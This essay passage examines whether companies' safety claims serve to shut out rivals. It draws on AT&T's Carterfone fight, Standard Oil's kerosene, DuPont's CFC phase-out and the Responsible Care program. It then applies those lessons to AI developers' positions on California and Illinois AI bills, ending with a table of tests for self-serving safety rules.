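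AT&T rewrote its rules but still prohibited most outside devices, including the Carterfone, which connected telephone calls to mobile radios. It argued that it couldn't be responsible for the network without complete control over every part. The FCC rejected this argument in *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968) because the ban covered harmless devices as well as harmful ones. AT&T could still block devices that caused harm and set reasonable technical standards for the rest.

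AT&T chose to require a protective device between its network and other companies' equipment instead of relying on standards. AT&T supplied the device, and the customer paid for it.

Uncontrolled connections to the telephone network were a real danger. The National Academy of Sciences' *A Technical Analysis of the Common Carrier/User Interconnections Area* (1970) found that they could expose repair workers, who handled the wires with bare hands, to dangerous voltages. Badly designed equipment could also interfere with other people's calls or dial wrong numbers. At least one later outside product, the Phonemate answering machine, did have a design fault that could have caused harm.

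But the panel also found that, like AT&T's device, an enforced program of standards and certification would prevent this harm if it covered installation and maintenance as well as the equipment. The panel added that some of AT&T's devices were complicated, only marginally effective and liable to make service worse.

When Litton, a maker of business telephone systems, sued AT&T, a jury had to consider whether AT&T's safety claims were sincere. The Second Circuit's *Litton Systems, Inc. v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company* (1983) describes internal documents that Litton used as evidence. In 1968, an AT&T task force called a protective device of this kind a "redundant, artificial and economic barrier" to customers who wanted their own equipment. In an internal report from about 1971, AT&T admitted that it found it almost impossible to cite cases of harm. Litton also pointed to two Atlanta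 hotels with the same brand of switchboard. Only the hotel that bought its switchboard directly from the manufacturer, rather than leasing it from AT&T, needed a protective device.

The jury found that AT&T had opposed certification in bad faith and awarded Litton about $92 million, which the law tripled. AT&T argued that state regulators had also opposed certification, that running a certification program itself could have broken antitrust law, and that Litton had failed because of its own mistakes. The appeals court upheld the verdict, but it had to view the evidence in the light most favorable to Litton. The verdict also doesn't show that AT&T's engineers were insincere in earlier decades, when few people had tested the alternatives.

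Certification could have given the public almost all the benefit of the restrictions, because it protected the network while letting other companies sell telephones. The FCC adopted it in 1975 and later extended it to business systems, but by then Litton had left the market. Although AT&T eventually lost, it benefited from the delay because it could keep selling while its rivals waited for permission.

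### Standard Oil and exploding lamps

Unlike AT&T, which used safety to keep rivals out, Standard Oil used it to sell its own product. In the 1860s and 1870s, some refiners left naphtha or gasoline in their kerosene because those liquids had few other uses. The mixture could make lamps explode, and these explosions killed many people. Standard used its name to promise customers a fuel of uniform quality. It could keep that promise because it tested its products and its large refineries could make them consistently.

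Safety explains only a small part of Standard's dominance, though. The company had roughly a tenth of US refining capacity when John D. Rockefeller and his partners incorporated it in 1870, and about 90% a decade later. Much of that growth came from buying competitors. In early 1872 alone, it bought most of the other refineries in Cleveland, whose owners sold largely because they feared Standard's deals with the railroads would ruin them. *Monopolization by "Raising Rivals' Costs"* (Granitz and Klein, 1996) treats the company as a case of Salop and Scheffman's strategy, but the costs were for transport, not safety. A reputation for reliable kerosene presumably helped Standard keep customers, but it can't explain such a sudden jump in market share.

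Standard was less keen on safety when a stricter rule threatened its sales. In the 1890s, British reformers wanted to raise the legal minimum flash point of lamp oil, the temperature at which its vapor can catch fire, from 73°F to 100°F. Standard's British affiliate opposed the change, which would have excluded much of the cheap oil it imported. Scottish producers supported it because their oil already met the proposed limit. The reformers were the Baptists and the Scottish producers the bootleggers, but their combined support did not make lamps safer.

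Consumers benefited from more uniform kerosene, and its price fell by more than half during the 1870s. Cheaper crude oil and better refining explain part of that fall, so consumers may not have needed a monopoly to get either benefit.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. DuPont disputed the evidence but promised to stop production if credible science showed that CFCs endangered health. The United States banned most uses of CFCs in sprays in 1978, and DuPont continued to oppose wider limits.

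In September 1986, DuPont changed its position and supported an international limit on CFCs. A cynical explanation is that it had substitutes ready and wanted a law that would force customers to buy them. In *There's Money in the Air* (1997), Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont expected to earn more from the substitutes, which would sell at higher prices and be harder for smaller producers to develop. A limit could also be profitable before any substitute was available, because it would make the remaining CFCs scarce. Congress later taxed CFCs, partly to capture this windfall.

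The order of events doesn't fit the cynical explanation well. Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) finds that DuPont had largely stopped its work on substitutes around 1980, when regulation seemed less likely, and stepped it up again only in 1986. The company had no finished replacement for most uses when it changed its position. By then, scientists had reported the Antarctic ozone hole, and an environmental group's lawsuit had put the US government on a timetable to decide on new rules. DuPont had good reason to prefer a global limit to a US-only one, which would have left its European rivals free to keep selling.

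There is stronger evidence that science influenced DuPont's next decision. Governments agreed in 1987, in the Montreal Protocol, to halve CFC production. In early March 1988, DuPont refused a request from three US senators to stop making CFCs. Later that month, a panel organized by NASA reported that ozone had already declined over much of the Northern Hemisphere, and within days DuPont announced that it would phase out production. Its commercial prospects can hardly have changed much in those few weeks. But phasing out CFCs was easier for DuPont because they brought in only about 2% of its revenue and it expected to sell the replacements.

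Sincere or not, DuPont was right about the danger by 1988, and its support made a strong treaty easier to reach. Scientists expect ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040. Some of the replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce them. The public still gained a great deal, and would probably have gained more if DuPont had accepted limits a decade earlier.

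### A code with no inspectors

A safety claim can also protect a whole industry from the government. After an accident at a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, public opinion turned against the whole chemical industry. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favorable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. In 1989, the industry's main US trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that all its members had to adopt.

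The codes required members to run certain programs but didn't set targets for results. King and Lenox note that a company that used less paper in its offices could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste. Members graded their own progress, no outsider checked the grades, and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short. This oversight was much weaker than the nuclear industry's system of peer inspection, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a joint agreement.

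King and Lenox warn that such a program can act as a "smoke screen". If every member displays the same badge, regulators and customers find it harder to identify the worst polluters, so those firms have the most to gain from joining.

King and Lenox found that the program's members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. This comparison could be unfair to the program if the companies that found it hardest to cut pollution were the most likely to join. When they allowed for fixed differences between companies, they found no statistically significant effect of membership. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger argue in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that this second result is imprecise because few plants had joined or left the program and the data on output were poor.

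Their own study covers 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001. To separate the program's effect from existing differences between companies that joined and those that didn't, they used features of a company's other plants to predict whether it would join. For example, strict local rules in New Jersey might make a company more likely to join without directly changing what its plant in Louisiana emits. They found no reduction in pollution per employee from membership. In some versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution was 7–9% higher than it would have been without the program, which offset about a year of the industry's normal progress. The method assumes that a company doesn't spread cleaner technology from one plant to another, and the number of employees is only a rough measure of output. Still, two studies using different methods found no benefit.

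The danger was real, but the public gained little if anything from the program's first decade. The companies' sincerity is harder to judge and probably varied. A giant like DuPont had a selfish reason to make the program work because it had so much at stake in the industry's reputation, while a small polluter could hide behind the giants. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that the association later added outside verification, and that Lenox credited the industry's general improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

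### Do AI developers want rules that shield them?

Critics say that frontier developers use safety claims to win regulation that protects them from competitors. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was harming start-ups. A month later, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that people who wanted regulatory capture were using dubious studies to scare the public so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. In 2026, *The American Conservative* made a similar charge, calling Amodei's pacing plan a cartel.

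Amodei replied to Sacks that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He also pointed out that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had supported, exempts small companies from its main requirements.

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, exempts nearly all start-ups because it applies only to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which few start-ups can afford. Of those developers, only the ones with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework. The law doesn't prohibit the release of open models. Trade groups that opposed the bill complained that it focused on large developers, even though a smaller one might also build a dangerous model.

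A revenue threshold protects small firms better than medium-sized ones. If compliance costs $3 million a year, it would take 0.6% of revenue from a developer that has just passed $500 million, but only 0.01% from one with $30 billion, Anthropic's annualized revenue in April 2026. The law could cost a growing rival sixty times as much relative to its revenue, although even 0.6% is unlikely to drive anyone out of the market.

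Anthropic was the only leading developer to endorse California's SB 53 before the legislature passed it. OpenAI didn't endorse it, and asked the governor to treat companies as compliant if they had already made similar commitments to the federal government or the European Union. This split fits the theory of raising rivals' costs, because Anthropic already published a safety framework and the law would add little to its own costs. The split also fits sincere concern about safety, since a careful company would want its own practices to become the minimum for everyone.

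Anthropic's position on an earlier bill, SB 1047, is more revealing. The bill, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have imposed stronger duties on the developers of the most expensive models. Anthropic asked legislators to remove the state's power to penalize a developer before any harm had occurred, and gave the bill only lukewarm support after they had weakened it. OpenAI opposed the bill. A company that mainly wanted heavy rules to hold back smaller rivals would have had reason to back the stronger version. But Anthropic's request also shows that it didn't welcome every strict rule on itself.

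Other bills would have shielded developers much more directly, by protecting them from lawsuits. California's SB 813, which stalled in 2025, would have let state-approved private organizations certify AI developers as safe. A certified developer would have had a legal defense if its model injured someone. The bill's main sponsor was Fathom, a nonprofit rather than a frontier developer. The bill had no size threshold because certification was voluntary, though large companies could have afforded it most easily.

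*Wired* reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would have protected frontier developers from liability for some mass-casualty disasters. To qualify, a developer had to publish safety reports and must not have caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill. Judging by Choi and colleagues' model, the bill could have weakened developers' incentive to be careful where outsiders most need that care.

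### Testing a self-serving claim

Outsiders have only indirect evidence of why a company supports a safety rule. They can check whether the rule restricts that company more than its competitors, whether anyone else can verify the claim behind the rule or compliance with it, and whether the company still supports the rule when the rule reduces its market share.

| Claim or rule | Does it bind its sponsor most? | Can outsiders verify it? | Does the sponsor support it at a cost? |
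|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T's protective device | No, it applied to rivals' equipment | Yes, and the FCC found it unnecessary | No, it protected AT&T's sales |
| DuPont's phase-out of CFCs | Yes, as the largest producer | Yes, through independent measurements of ozone | Partly, since DuPont expected to sell substitutes |
| Responsible Care before 2002 | It bound all members, but loosely | No | Hardly tested, since members chose their own targets |
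| Anthropic's support for SB 53 | No, it binds all large developers equally | Partly, through published frameworks and incident reports | Hardly tested, since Anthropic already did most of it |
| OpenAI's support for SB 3444 | No, it would have reduced OpenAI's liability | Partly, through published reports | No, it would have saved OpenAI money |

SB 53's most obvious gap is verification. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement before the bill passed. Without audits, published frameworks could become the kind of smoke screen that King and Lenox describe, making careful and careless developers look alike.

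Another useful question from the AT&T case is whether a less restrictive rule would provide the same protection. Certification protected the telephone network just as well as AT&T's device did, so safety couldn't justify the device's extra cost to rivals. Similarly, a developer that wants to ban open models because criminals might misuse them should have to show that testing the models before release wouldn't be enough.

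A rule that fails these tests may still be good. The Scottish oil producers would have failed the test of cost, since the higher flash point suited them, but the higher flash point would still have prevented fires. The tests indicate how far to trust the sponsor's claims, and independent evidence has to establish the danger.

The hardest test of frontier developers' safety claims would be a limit that takes away the leader's position, such as a cap on the most capable systems. If the leading company supported such a cap and let outsiders check its compliance, it would be hard to argue that it only wanted to protect its market share.
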